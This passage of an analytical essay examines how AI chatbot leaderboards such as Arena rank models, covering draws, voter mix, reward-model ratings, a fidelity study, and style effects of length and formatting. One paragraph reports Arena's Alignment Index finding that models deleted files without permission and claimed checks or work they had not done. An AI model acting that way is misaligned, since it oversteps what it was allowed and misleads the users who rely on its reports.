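The Bradley–Terry formula covers only wins and losses, but in a large share of Arena's votes, the voter chooses no winner. According to Tang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena counted each draw as half a win and half a loss for each model, which brings their ratings closer together. For example, if K beats L 60–40, K leads by 70 points. Adding 50 draws gives K the equivalent of 85 wins in 150 battles and reduces its lead to 47 points.

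Treating a draw as evidence that two models are equal is reasonable if people vote for a draw because the models are equally good. To test this, Tang and colleagues used three sets of Arena battles, about 160,000 in total, of which 30–40% were draws. They predicted each result, including draws, from the ratings at that point and then updated the ratings. When they skipped the update after every draw, the predictions became slightly more accurate on average under all four rating systems they tried. The relative gain was 1.1% for Bradley–Terry and 3.0% for Elo. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference. These gains are small, but if draws were good evidence that two models are equal, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

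Draws seem to depend more on the prompt than on how close the two models' ratings are. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. They were slightly rarer only among the tenth of pairings with the largest rating gaps. Two models will probably both name the capital of France correctly, for example, but that draw is not evidence that they would do equally well on a harder question.

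*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* keeps the draws and models them explicitly, which fits Arena's data significantly better. Both approaches do better than treating a draw as half a win.

A vote of "both are bad" differs from other draws because the voter compares the outputs with their own idea of an acceptable answer. It is the closest thing on an arena to an absolute judgment. Arena acknowledges that a tie can mean two similarly strong outputs or two similarly weak ones, but a ranking that counts both kinds as half a win for each model loses this distinction. For example, if K wins 30 battles against L, loses 20 and draws 50, K leads by 35 points whether the voters in those 50 draws were happy with both outputs or thought both were useless.

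An arena could publish the share of each model's battles that end in "both are bad". This share would be an imperfect measure of quality, because it would miss a weak model's bad answers whenever the opponent answered well, but it would add information that the rating leaves out.

### When one strength is not enough

The formula also assumes that a model's results against one opponent predict its results against others. When this assumption fails, a model that beats every other model head to head may not rank first, and adding a copy of one model can change the order of the others (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, 2026).

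As a small example of both, suppose each pair again has 100 battles, but K beats L 70–30, K beats M 60–40 and L beats M 85–15. When every pair has the same number of battles, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of total wins, so K is first with 130, L second with 115 and M third with 55. Now the developer of M releases a near-identical model, which gets the same results as M against K and L and splits its battles with M evenly. K gains 60 wins for a total of 190, and L gains 85 for a total of 200. L is now first, although no voter has changed their mind and K still beats each of the other three models.

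The example works only if L loses clearly to K but does much better than K against M. It isn't clear how often this happens among real models, but near-copies are common on arenas. The November leaderboard lists 427 models, including many versions of the same model that differ only in release date or in how long they reason before answering.

### Whose preferences?

Arena collects votes from whoever visits, on whatever they ask, whereas a poll tries to choose respondents who resemble the population. By January 2024, 77% of its conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, with every other language below 2%. In November 2026, Arena (2026) classed 3.1 million of the 9.2 million votes on the Text leaderboard, about a third, as "Software & IT Services", so the rating suits a programmer better than someone who wants help with a letter. Arena's "Expert" category, which selects prompts for specificity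 and depth of reasoning, contained 5.5% of all prompts when Arena introduced it.

The platform's own decisions, though not improper, also change the mix of people and prompts that an "overall" rating averages over. Arena limits how often the most repeated prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes, and discards conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-model chats into battles, and in May it began counting the votes from them. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. The votes also had two new biases, toward the output on the left and toward models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the chat, so Arena added terms to the regression to correct for them.

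Averaging also hides differences in taste. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, tried to measure these differences by building a separate leaderboard for each voter. From a public set of Arena votes by 13,383 users, they kept the 115 who had judged at least 25 battles. They ranked the models each user had seen, then computed the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the one from everyone's votes. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo. They conclude that aggregate rankings fail to capture most users' preferences.

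There are probably too few data to support this. The 115 users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and there were 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of a user's battles. If all users had the same tastes and the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points, chance alone would lower the correlation between a user's ranking by win rate and the true ranking to about 0.55 for a user with 59 battles and about 0.4 for a user with 25. The observed correlation of 0.43 is in that range.

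The difference between the two methods also points to small samples, since both methods used the same votes from the same users. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but a simpler explanation is that it handles small samples badly. A model that has won both of its battles has no finite maximum-likelihood strength, because a higher strength always makes two wins more probable. Elo prevents such extremes by starting every model at the same rating and moving it by at most 32 points per battle. Users may well differ as much as the paper suggests, but showing this would require more votes per person. One could then split each user's votes in half and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the crowd.

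Khalaf and colleagues use an invented example to show how a single set of ratings can misrepresent groups of voters who disagree. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 1 to model 3, each with 80% of the votes. Spanish speakers agree on the first two comparisons, but 80% of their votes favor model 3 over model 1. If the groups are equally large, their combined votes on models 1 and 3 split 50–50. A Bradley–Terry fit to the combined votes nevertheless puts model 1 about 145 points above model 3, which predicts that model 1 will win 70% of their battles. It actually wins 80% among English speakers, 20% among Spanish speakers and 50% overall.

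The researchers then divided real Arena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. They computed a "maximal lottery" rather than a ranking. This is a set of probabilities for picking a model at random so that the pick does not lose on average to any single model. For the combined votes, the lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that model did noticeably worse with users of some languages. The lottery with the best result in its worst language group spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. This shows that the overall winner was not the safest choice for every group, although it does not show a complete reversal between two languages like the one in the invented example.

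### Votes from a reward model

By June 2026, Arena had more than 10 million monthly users and had hosted over 700 million conversations. Even at that scale, collecting enough votes for a new model takes days. On 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026), Arena introduced AutoEval, which supplies provisional ratings in under an hour.

AutoEval uses a reward model, which is trained on millions of Arena votes to score any output by how much people will like it. AutoEval takes real prompts and outputs from recent battles and has a new model answer the same prompts. For each prompt, the reward model scores both outputs, and a formula converts the difference between the scores into a probability that a voter would prefer the new model's output. Arena counts these probabilities as fractional votes, combines them with human votes on the other models and computes the ratings as usual.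 Each provisional score has an "AutoEval" label until enough people have voted.

To check the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation between its ratings and those from human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their ratings were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15. These results are impressive, but they are least informative about the top models, which readers care about most. On the November leaderboard, the gaps between neighbours in the first five places were 7, 8, 0 and 5 points, all under 10.

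An AutoEval score predicts voters' preferences, so it cannot measure correctness better than their votes do. Because the reward model receives the prompt and the output but no information about the voter, it has to learn some average of people's tastes. Arena also notes that those tastes change over time, which means the reward model has to be retrained.

### Scores that do not come from votes

Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, is one of two newer Arena rankings that depend less on asking people which output they prefer. It ranks models that carry out tasks with tools, such as writing and running code. Arena assigns models to sessions at random. At first, the signals it recorded included whether the user marked the task as a success, whether the model followed corrections and whether it tried to use tools that did not exist. Because the assignment is random, Arena can attribute differences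 in the average results to the models.

Arena's original "steerability" signal recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. A model could therefore earn credit only after making a mistake, and making more mistakes gave it more chances to pass. In September, Arena changed the definition to count every turn it could judge.

The Alignment Index followed on 8 October 2026. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 agent sessions, looking for unauthorised actions, false attribution (crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source) and "deceptive completion" (claiming to have finished work the model had not done). Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had never run. A user who believes such a report may be satisfied, so a preference vote could easily miss the failure.

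The index also orders the models differently from the Text leaderboard. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's latest funding round, several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the index's first version. No OpenAI model was in the top fifteen on the Text leaderboard in November. The two rankings cover different tasks as well as different qualities, so this difference alone can't show that voters overlook misconduct.

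### Neither good nor right

A rating of 1,527 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' ratings. Subtracting 1,000 points from every model's rating would not change any predicted result. The ratings would also stay the same if every model got worse but voters still chose between them in the same proportions. The top-rated model might therefore satisfy nearly everyone or just disappoint users less than the others do. Finding out would require asking users whether the output was good enough, which an arena does only indirectly, through the "both are bad" button.

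The same is true of correctness. If every model on the leaderboard wrongly defined the p-value as the probability that a result arose by chance, voters would still choose between their explanations, and one model would come first. A high rating is evidence of correctness only to the extent that voters notice errors and vote against them.

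## A study that found a gap in fidelity between ten models

Aledhari and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that fidelity and preference can diverge. Their raters gave two of the ten models much better scores than the other eight, although Arena voters had not separated the same models this way. Aledhari and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things. The gap is large, but it could have several causes, and their data aren't enough to distinguish them.

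The ten models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3.1, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B, Perplexity (which searches the web before it answers) and GPT-5.2 twice, once through ChatGPT and once through GitHub Copilot. Between December 2025 and February 2026, each of the 47 raters pasted all 62 questions into each model's ordinary website, with default settings and a new chat for every question. Each of the 29,140 ratings is therefore for a separately generated output that no other rater scored. The work was unpaid and took each rater about 60 hours, or roughly 2,800 hours in total, which helps explain why such evaluations are rare.

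### From deviations back to ratings

Claude deviated from the references by 47.0% on average and Gemini by 49.4%. The other eight models ranged from 77.6% (Llama) to 80.5% (DeepSeek and Qwen). A deviation of D corresponds to an average rating of 5 − 4D, so Claude averaged 3.1 out of 5, Gemini 3.0 and the others 1.8 or 1.9. The table shows the results for each area, converted in the same way.

| Area | Claude | Gemini | The other eight |
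|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and language | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Mathematics | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.8–2.0 |
| Coding | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Conversation | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1.8–2.0 |
| Safety and ethics | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.0–2.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.6–1.7 |
| All 62 questions | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8–1.9 |

The best model reached only the middle of the scale, and the eight models below the top two averaged slightly under 2. The rubric labels a 2 "mostly unfaithful", meaning the output addresses the topic but major errors or omissions dominate. The paper misleadingly describes the top two as deviating on about half of the "assessed dimensions". Raters gave each output one overall score, so 47% is a position on the scale, not the share of the reference that Claude missed.

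Results on single questions were more extreme. On one reasoning question, Gemini averaged 4.5 and Claude 4.2, while each of the other eight averaged 1.4. On one coding question, Gemini averaged 4.7, Claude 2.3 and the others between 1.3 and 1.5. Gemini had the lowest deviation on 31 questions, Claude on 29 and the other eight combined on two.

Claude and Gemini did well on different questions. The correlation between their deviations across the 62 questions was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together. Among the other eight models, every pair had a correlation of at least 0.85.

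The other eight scored so similarly that Aledhari and colleagues treat them as equivalent. Their tests put every pair within 5 percentage points, or 0.2 of a rating point. Their order isn't entirely random, though. When the researchers redrew the 62 questions at random 10,000 times, Llama came third in 91% of the draws.

### The argument for two constructs

Aledhari and colleagues argue from three premises:

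1. A vote is a relative judgment, and fluency and formatting influence it.
2. A fidelity rating is an absolute judgment anchored in expert knowledge.
3. The fidelity ratings separate Claude and Gemini sharply from the other eight models, and Arena does not.

The study concludes that fidelity and preference are distinct constructs, so the choice of method affects the ranking. It therefore advises organisations to include fidelity assessments when they choose models for knowledge-intensive tasks.

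Arena voters compare outputs instead of rating each one separately, but this alone would not change the order of the models. Someone who would rate one output 5 and another 3 would also vote for the first, if they applied the same standard both times. The argument therefore depends on the claim that fluency and formatting lead voters to apply a different standard. Aledhari and colleagues collected no votes, so they rely on earlier research for this claim.

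The premise about expert knowledge is true of the references but only partly true of the raters. The 47 raters included 11 software engineers, eight data scientists, six health workers and five lawyers, and each rated outputs in all six areas. A lawyer rating an explanation of code has little to go on except the study's single reference for that question. An expert programmer might know that a different solution also works, but the lawyer probably doesn't.

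The researchers acknowledge that a correct and complete answer could deviate strongly from the reference, and that fidelity is not the same as correctness. This distinction weakens their practical advice, because people who use models for knowledge-intensive work usually need correct answers more than answers that match a particular text.

### The same models on Arena

The paper and its supplement report no Arena ratings to support the third premise. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* shows where seven of the ten models stood in mid-January 2026, about halfway through the rating period.

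| Model | Average fidelity rating | Fidelity order | Place on Arena | Arena order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.12 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.02 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.90 | 3 | 132 | 7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.87 | 4 | 49 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.84 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 (ChatGPT) | 1.78 | 6 | 19 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.78 | 7 | 38 | 5 |

The squared differences in rank between the two lists add up to 42, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 252/336 = 0.25. Of the 21 pairs of models, the two lists order 12 the same way and 9 in opposite ways, so Kendall's τ is 0.14. Two unrelated orders of seven models would have a τ at least this high 39% of the time. The correlation alone therefore gives no good reason to think the two lists are related, but seven models are too few to show that they are unrelated.

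Seven of the nine reversed pairs are between models in the group that Aledhari and colleagues treat as equivalent. Another is Claude and Gemini, whose confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Only one reversed pair, Claude and Grok, has a model on each side of the large gap in fidelity. The table has ten such pairs, and Arena ranks the other nine in the same order as the fidelity ratings do.

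The third premise is right that Arena shows a much smaller gap between models than the fidelity ratings do. In a copy of Arena's ratings from March 2026, published in CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, Gemini 3 Flash had 1,475 points, Grok 4.1 had 1,461 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1,453. With an eight-point lead, Grok should win about 51% of its decisive battles with Claude. But in the fidelity study, Claude had a lower average deviation than Grok on 56 of the 62 questions. If people had voted on all 62 and always picked the model with the lower deviation, Claude would have won 90% of the battles, which corresponds to a lead of almost 390 points.

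Conversely, some models that are far apart on Arena have nearly equal fidelity ratings. Grok was 6th on Arena and Llama 132nd, yet their fidelity ratings differ by only 0.06, with Llama ahead. The raters may have been unable to express differences among the eight weaker models because they had already placed most of those models' outputs near the bottom of the scale.

The rank correlation depends heavily on which version of GPT-5.2 is used. MUFG's *Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), a review by the Japanese bank, lists a chat version of GPT-5.2 fifth in Arena's February top ten, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. This version may be closer to what the raters saw, because they used ChatGPT's website. Using it moves ChatGPT to the top of the Arena order and changes ρ from 0.25 to −0.11. The Arena order then matches the fidelity ratings on only seven of the ten pairs with one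 model on each side of the gap.

Using later data makes less difference. Arena's November 2026 leaderboard ranks the seven models in the same order as in January. It places the July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, if that is the version the raters used, between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Medium 3.1. Including it gives a ρ of 0.28. Adding Copilot would only count GPT-5.2 twice. Arena (2026) rated a Perplexity model on a separate leaderboard for web search, where it came 11th of 19 in late January, but ratings from different leaderboards are not comparable.

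The release dates in the study's supplement also make it hard to match versions. The supplement lists December 2025 for both Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1, but Willison (2025) quotes an April 2025 announcement that the platform was adding Maverick, and Arena's changelog lists Grok 4.1 under 17 November. The supplement's dates may be simple mistakes, but they leave some doubt about which version each website was running.

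### Different questions and settings

Even if all three premises are true, they don't establish that fidelity and preference are distinct, because no one voted on the outputs in the fidelity study. Claude might do unusually well on these 62 questions but about as well as Grok on the requests that Arena's visitors make. If so, a vote on the answers to those questions could have produced the same large gap as the ratings.

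The models' settings may differ too. The raters used consumer websites, which can add hidden instructions, personalisation or web search, whereas an arena sends the prompt to the model through its own system. Aledhari and colleagues point out that ChatGPT and Copilot, which ran the same model on different sites, scored almost the same (80.4% and 79.9%). This is weak evidence that settings don't matter, because Llama and Qwen also scored almost the same, even though different companies made them. The researchers say they can't tell from their data whether settings contributed to the gap between the top two models and the rest.

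### Low scores in mathematics

The eight weaker models scored surprisingly low. In mathematics they averaged between 1.8 and 2.0, which would normally mean that major errors or omissions dominated their answers. That is hard to believe of eight leading systems from early 2026 unless the questions were very difficult. GPT-5.2, for example, ranked near the bottom for fidelity, but according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it led a test by the firm Artificial Analysis in which Gemini 3 Pro compared models' outputs. In that test, however, GPT-5.2 ran at a much higher reasoning setting than a website's default.

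More likely, many of the outputs were correct but differed from the reference. The questions were open-ended, so even a mathematical answer could reach the right result by another method, omit an explanation given in the reference or emphasise a different point. A strict rater could give such an answer a 2 under the rubric.

Mathematicians could test this by marking the same outputs as right or wrong without seeing the references. If ChatGPT's answers were mostly right, its rating of 1.8 would reflect the choice of reference more than the quality of its mathematics. If they were mostly wrong, the ratings would be much more convincing. Aledhari and colleagues say they will release the questions, references and ratings on publication, which would let other researchers run part of this check.

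### Did the references favour two models?

The references could also explain why Claude and Gemini stood out. If some happened to resemble the way Claude answers questions and others the way Gemini does, each of the two would do well on a different set of questions. Their scores would be nearly uncorrelated, and the other eight models would do badly on both sets. The study found much the same pattern. On professional knowledge, for instance, Claude averaged 3.2, while Gemini scored as low as the other eight.

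Such a resemblance could arise by chance, or because some of the experts used a chatbot while drafting. The paper reports that the experts had no ties to the developers, but not whether they used AI tools. Chatbot use remains possible, but if models had helped to write the references, the outputs most similar to them in wording should have received the best ratings, and they didn't.

In response to the worry about references, Aledhari and colleagues cite the expert review and the neutral style. They also argue that any remaining bias affects all models equally because every rater scored every model against the same references. But using the same references doesn't mean that their bias affects every model equally. If a reference on buying a used car emphasises mileage and service history, it helps models that discuss those topics and hurts models that discuss insurance.

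Their best reply is that the gap between the two groups of models ranged from 0 to 73 percentage points across questions, although all the references had the same style. A general preference for plain prose would have produced a more uniform gap. This is good evidence against a simple style effect. But the content of the references varied from question to question, so a bias in what the experts chose to include could easily produce gaps of different sizes.

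The researchers also checked whether a few unusual data points were responsible for the gap. One rater's scores were the furthest from the references in 68% of model-question combinations, but removing that rater lowered the deviations of Claude and Gemini by only 0.4 points each. Leaving out any one of the six areas barely changed the models' order. Refusals counted as a 1, and Claude and Gemini refused most often, so excluding refusals slightly widened the gap. The gap is therefore a stable feature of these ratings. But all these checks use the same references, so they don't test whether the references were fair.

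### Could raters recognise the models?

The raters scored the outputs in a shuffled order with the model names hidden, but they had earlier collected all the outputs themselves from ten named websites. Some may have remembered a distinctive answer, or recognised a model's usual tone or layout, since more than three quarters of the raters used language models every day for work. The paper doesn't report whether the raters were asked to guess which model wrote an output, a check that would have shown how well the blinding worked.

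Raters may have scored Claude and Gemini more generously if they recognised the models and expected them to be better. But expectations alone probably can't explain the results. Raters who favoured Gemini would not have given it a 1.7 on professional knowledge, and a fixed preference wouldn't produce a gap that disappears on some questions. Recognition might still have enlarged a real difference. Having one group collect the outputs and another rate them would have avoided the problem.

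Aledhari and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.84 for single ratings. This measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree completely and close to 0 when their ratings are unrelated. Because ratings are whole numbers, an average of 1.8 is possible only if at least a fifth of the raters gave a 1. By the same reasoning, the averages in the supplement limit the correlation to about 0.75, or somewhat more in a version that ignores how lenient each rater is. To reach 0.84, the raters would have had to agree almost as closely as a five-point scale allows, apart from differences in leniency.

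That would be remarkable, since no two of them rated the same output. It could happen if each model gave nearly the same answer every time, or if raters responded more to the model and the question than to the particular text they were rating. The individual ratings would help show which is more likely.

### What text similarity leaves unexplained

Aledhari and colleagues also compared the human ratings with automated scores. A program measured how similar each output was to the reference in meaning, vocabulary, length, grammar and sentiment. The combined similarity score had a correlation of 0.134 with deviation, so it explained only 1.8% of the variance (0.134² ≈ 0.018). The correlation also had the wrong sign, with outputs more similar to the references receiving slightly worse ratings.

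The researchers then trained several statistical models to predict the deviations from these features. On data held back from training, all of them did worse than always predicting the average. Aledhari and colleagues infer that the raters perceived a kind of quality that automated metrics cannot detect. They also report that the difference between Claude and ChatGPT was 33.5 percentage points in the human ratings but only 1.2 points in the similarity scores, which they call a 28-fold compression.

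That last comparison means little because a point of deviation is a fixed fraction of the rating scale and a point of text similarity is not. Ordinary answers to the same question are also bound to be fairly similar. The ranking of the models is easier to interpret. Claude has the highest combined similarity score of the ten. On similarity of meaning alone, Claude is first and Gemini second, as in the human ratings. The automated scores therefore reflect some of the difference between models, even though they fail to predict the ratings of particular outputs.

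The features were also too crude to detect an invalid proof or a missing but crucial "not". An LLM judge with access to the reference would have been a stronger test, since Krumdick and colleagues found that even a weak judge of this kind beat word-overlap and embedding methods. Without that test, the results show only that these seven features failed, and other automated methods might still be able to measure fidelity.

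The features' failure to predict the scores also doesn't show that the raters were tracking quality. If raters had recognised outputs from Claude and Gemini and added a point to their scores, length, vocabulary and similarity to the reference would predict that extra point as poorly as they would predict a subtle judgment about content.

Aledhari and colleagues cite closer agreement among raters about the two top models, Claude and Gemini, as further evidence. According to their methods, this means that the similarity scores of outputs collected by different raters varied less for those two models. That suggests Claude and Gemini gave more consistent answers from one chat to the next, but it doesn't show that people agreed more about how good the answers were.

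## How length, formatting and tone sway votes

Aledhari and colleagues had no votes with which to test how fluency and formatting affect voters, but arenas have plenty. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a report on that company's own arena, an output 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. (A token is a word or part of a word. Ties probably account for the remaining 13%.)

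The models that write more may also be better, so these figures alone don't show that length itself wins votes. Style control is meant to separate the effect of a model's strength on votes from the effect of its outputs' length and formatting.

### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced the method on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. LMSYS counts the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in each output. Models write the headers, bold passages and lists in Markdown, which uses simple symbols that the website displays as formatting.

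For each feature, LMSYS then divides the difference between the two outputs by their sum:

(A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Dividing by the sum makes the measure proportional. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 when the outputs have 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 when they have 40 and 20. LMSYS also rescales each feature's values so that their standard deviation across battles is 1, and z denotes the rescaled value.

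Style control adds one term for each feature to the difference in strengths in the Bradley–Terry equation:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = ξᵢ − ξⱼ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The style coefficients γ (gamma) are the same for every model, and the regression estimates them together with the models' strengths. Because each model has its own strength term, the coefficients mostly reflect how votes change when a model writes more or less than it usually does.

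Suppose that K beats L in 60% of their battles, a lead of 0.41 logits or 70 rating points, and that K's outputs are always one standard deviation longer. If the coefficient for length is 0.25, length accounts for 0.25 logits of the lead. The remaining 0.16, or about 27 points, is the gap between their adjusted strengths. At that gap, K would be expected to win 54% of battles in which both outputs had the same length and formatting.

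No one has observed those battles. Since K's outputs are always longer than L's, the prediction depends entirely on a coefficient estimated from other models' battles. We also can't use it to predict how K would do if its developer made its outputs shorter, because shorter outputs might leave out something voters wanted.

### The first adjusted ranking

In the 2024 data, the coefficient was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. An output one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong model would therefore win 56% of the time. One standard deviation more of lists, headers or bold text alone would raise the chance of winning from 50% to less than 51%.

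If the two answers about p = 0.03, A and B, have 60 and 600 tokens, their relative difference in length is 540/660, or 0.82. With an assumed standard deviation of 0.4 across battles, B is about two standard deviations longer. That alone would give B a 62% chance of winning if the models were equally strong.

Formatting looked more important when LMSYS left length out of the regression. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, for bold text to 0.056 and for headers to 0.044. Longer outputs tend to contain more formatting, so the formatting coefficients then included part of the effect of length.

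The table shows how the overall ranks of six models changed. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After the adjustment, five models that had shared sixth place ranked between fourth and eighteenth. LMSYS opened its post by asking why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise, and the adjusted ranking fits that experience better. This makes the adjustment plausible, but it isn't independent evidence that the new order is right.

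### Tone and emoji

Arena later extended the method to what it calls sentiment control. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classifies the chatbot's tone in each conversation as very positive, positive, neutral, negative or very negative. The regression then includes tone and emoji count alongside the original features. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose.

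Arena found that very positive outputs won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral outputs lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative outputs beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask for rudeness with prompts such as "Roast me". These are raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models wrote cheerfully.

### The French arena

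Two studies from autumn 2026 estimated style effects on other arenas. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 French-language battles from compar:IA, the French government's arena, counting only those with a winner. It used the plain difference in each feature between the two outputs, whereas Arena uses the relative difference, so the two sets of coefficients are not on the same scale. The table shows how the odds of winning change when each feature increases by one standard deviation.

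| Feature | On its own | With all five formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

A 19% increase in the odds gives a model a 54% chance of beating an equally strong one, equivalent to a lead of 30 rating points. But the figure for bold text ranges from 11% to 27% depending on what else is in the regression. The last column uses only the 127,092 battles with complete measurements, but this makes little difference. The features occur together so often that no column isolates the effect of bold text.

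Controlling for the five formatting features significantly changed, in the statistical sense, the ratings of 87 of the 116 models (75%), yet the adjusted and raw ratings had a correlation of 0.985. Both can be true because a correlation across the whole list mostly reflects the large gaps between strong and weak models, while a large number of votes makes even small shifts detectable. Near the top, where models are close together, a modest shift can move a model many places. Mistral Large fell from third to 24th and Mistral Medium from second to 15th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

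Rankings also depend on the choice of controls. When Zilinskas and colleagues added controls for length and several measures of language, 36 models moved at least ten places from their raw ranks. The public compar:IA leaderboard has its own style control, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first in July 2026.

The association between bold text and votes also varied by situation. One standard deviation more bold text went with 30% better odds of winning when the user voted after a single exchange, but only 7% after several. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. However, users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways. More bold text went with better odds in all 14 subject areas, from 15% better in education to 64% in politics. Among nine types of task, the only negative estimate was for translation, where bold text has little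 use.

### RSI Arena

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant. Visitors at a conference and online then compared these assistants and NVIDIA's own, built from the same base model. In a second stage, the agents used the votes to train their models further, and people compared the new versions.

In the first stage, the longer output won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Its share rose from 57% when the lengths were similar to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Huang and colleagues used the same four features and relative differences as LMSYS, so their coefficients can be compared with LMSYS's.

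| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first stage | RSI Arena, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |
| Sum | 0.323 | 0.679 | 0.726 |

The individual coefficients change considerably between the two stages. Bold text seems to matter in the first but not in the second, while the coefficient for length more than doubles. The estimates come from only 795 and 1,096 votes, so they have wide margins of error. But the coefficients add up to similar totals in both stages. An output one standard deviation ahead on all four features would win 66% of the time in the first stage and 67% in the second, compared with 58% in the 2024 data. It is therefore much clearer that people favoured long, formatted outputs than which feature they were responding to.

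Style control reduced the gap between the best and worst of the ten agents' models from 365 points to 208. It also removed the 21-point lead that NVIDIA's assistant had over the best agent's model. The two were also level after adjustment in the second stage, yet NVIDIA's assistant won 39 and lost 18 of the 65 battles between them in a final round. Some of those battles involved web search, and the ratings leave these out, but the result still shows that two models can tie on an adjusted leaderboard even when people clearly prefer one of them.

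Arena's rankings have used style control by default since May 2025. One exception is the leaderboard for models that search the web. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on those models differently and returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model while it studied the difference.

### Accuracy against style

None of these regressions includes a measure of whether an output is correct. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) adds one in a choice model fitted to 115,396 English-language Arena battles from mid-2024 and mid-2025, involving 105 language models.

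An LLM judge, Z.ai's GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of every output from 0 to 10. It had the prompt and the output but no reference answer, so the score is one model's judgment of correctness and does not measure fidelity. For creative prompts with no facts to check, it scored internal consistency and whether the output followed the instructions.

The choice model gives each output a value to the voter, measured in logits:

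value = model effect + style effects − w × L(s)

The model effect covers whatever makes one language model's outputs more popular than another's that the other terms don't explain. The style effects cover thirteen features, including length, bold text, tables, links, emoji and tone. L(s) is the value an output loses when its accuracy score is s instead of 10, and w is the weight a particular user gives to accuracy, with an average of 1. The researchers required the loss to grow as the score falls but let each of the ten steps be any size.

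The difference in value between two outputs determines each one's chance of winning, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Users can also reject both outputs, which the model treats as a third option. A tie counts as half a vote for each. The table shows the estimated losses for an average user and prompt. Its last column gives the chance of beating an output that scored 10, if the two are otherwise alike and the user doesn't reject both.

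| Accuracy score | Loss L(s) in logits | Chance of beating a 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 21% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 5% |
| 0 | 5.2 | under 1% |

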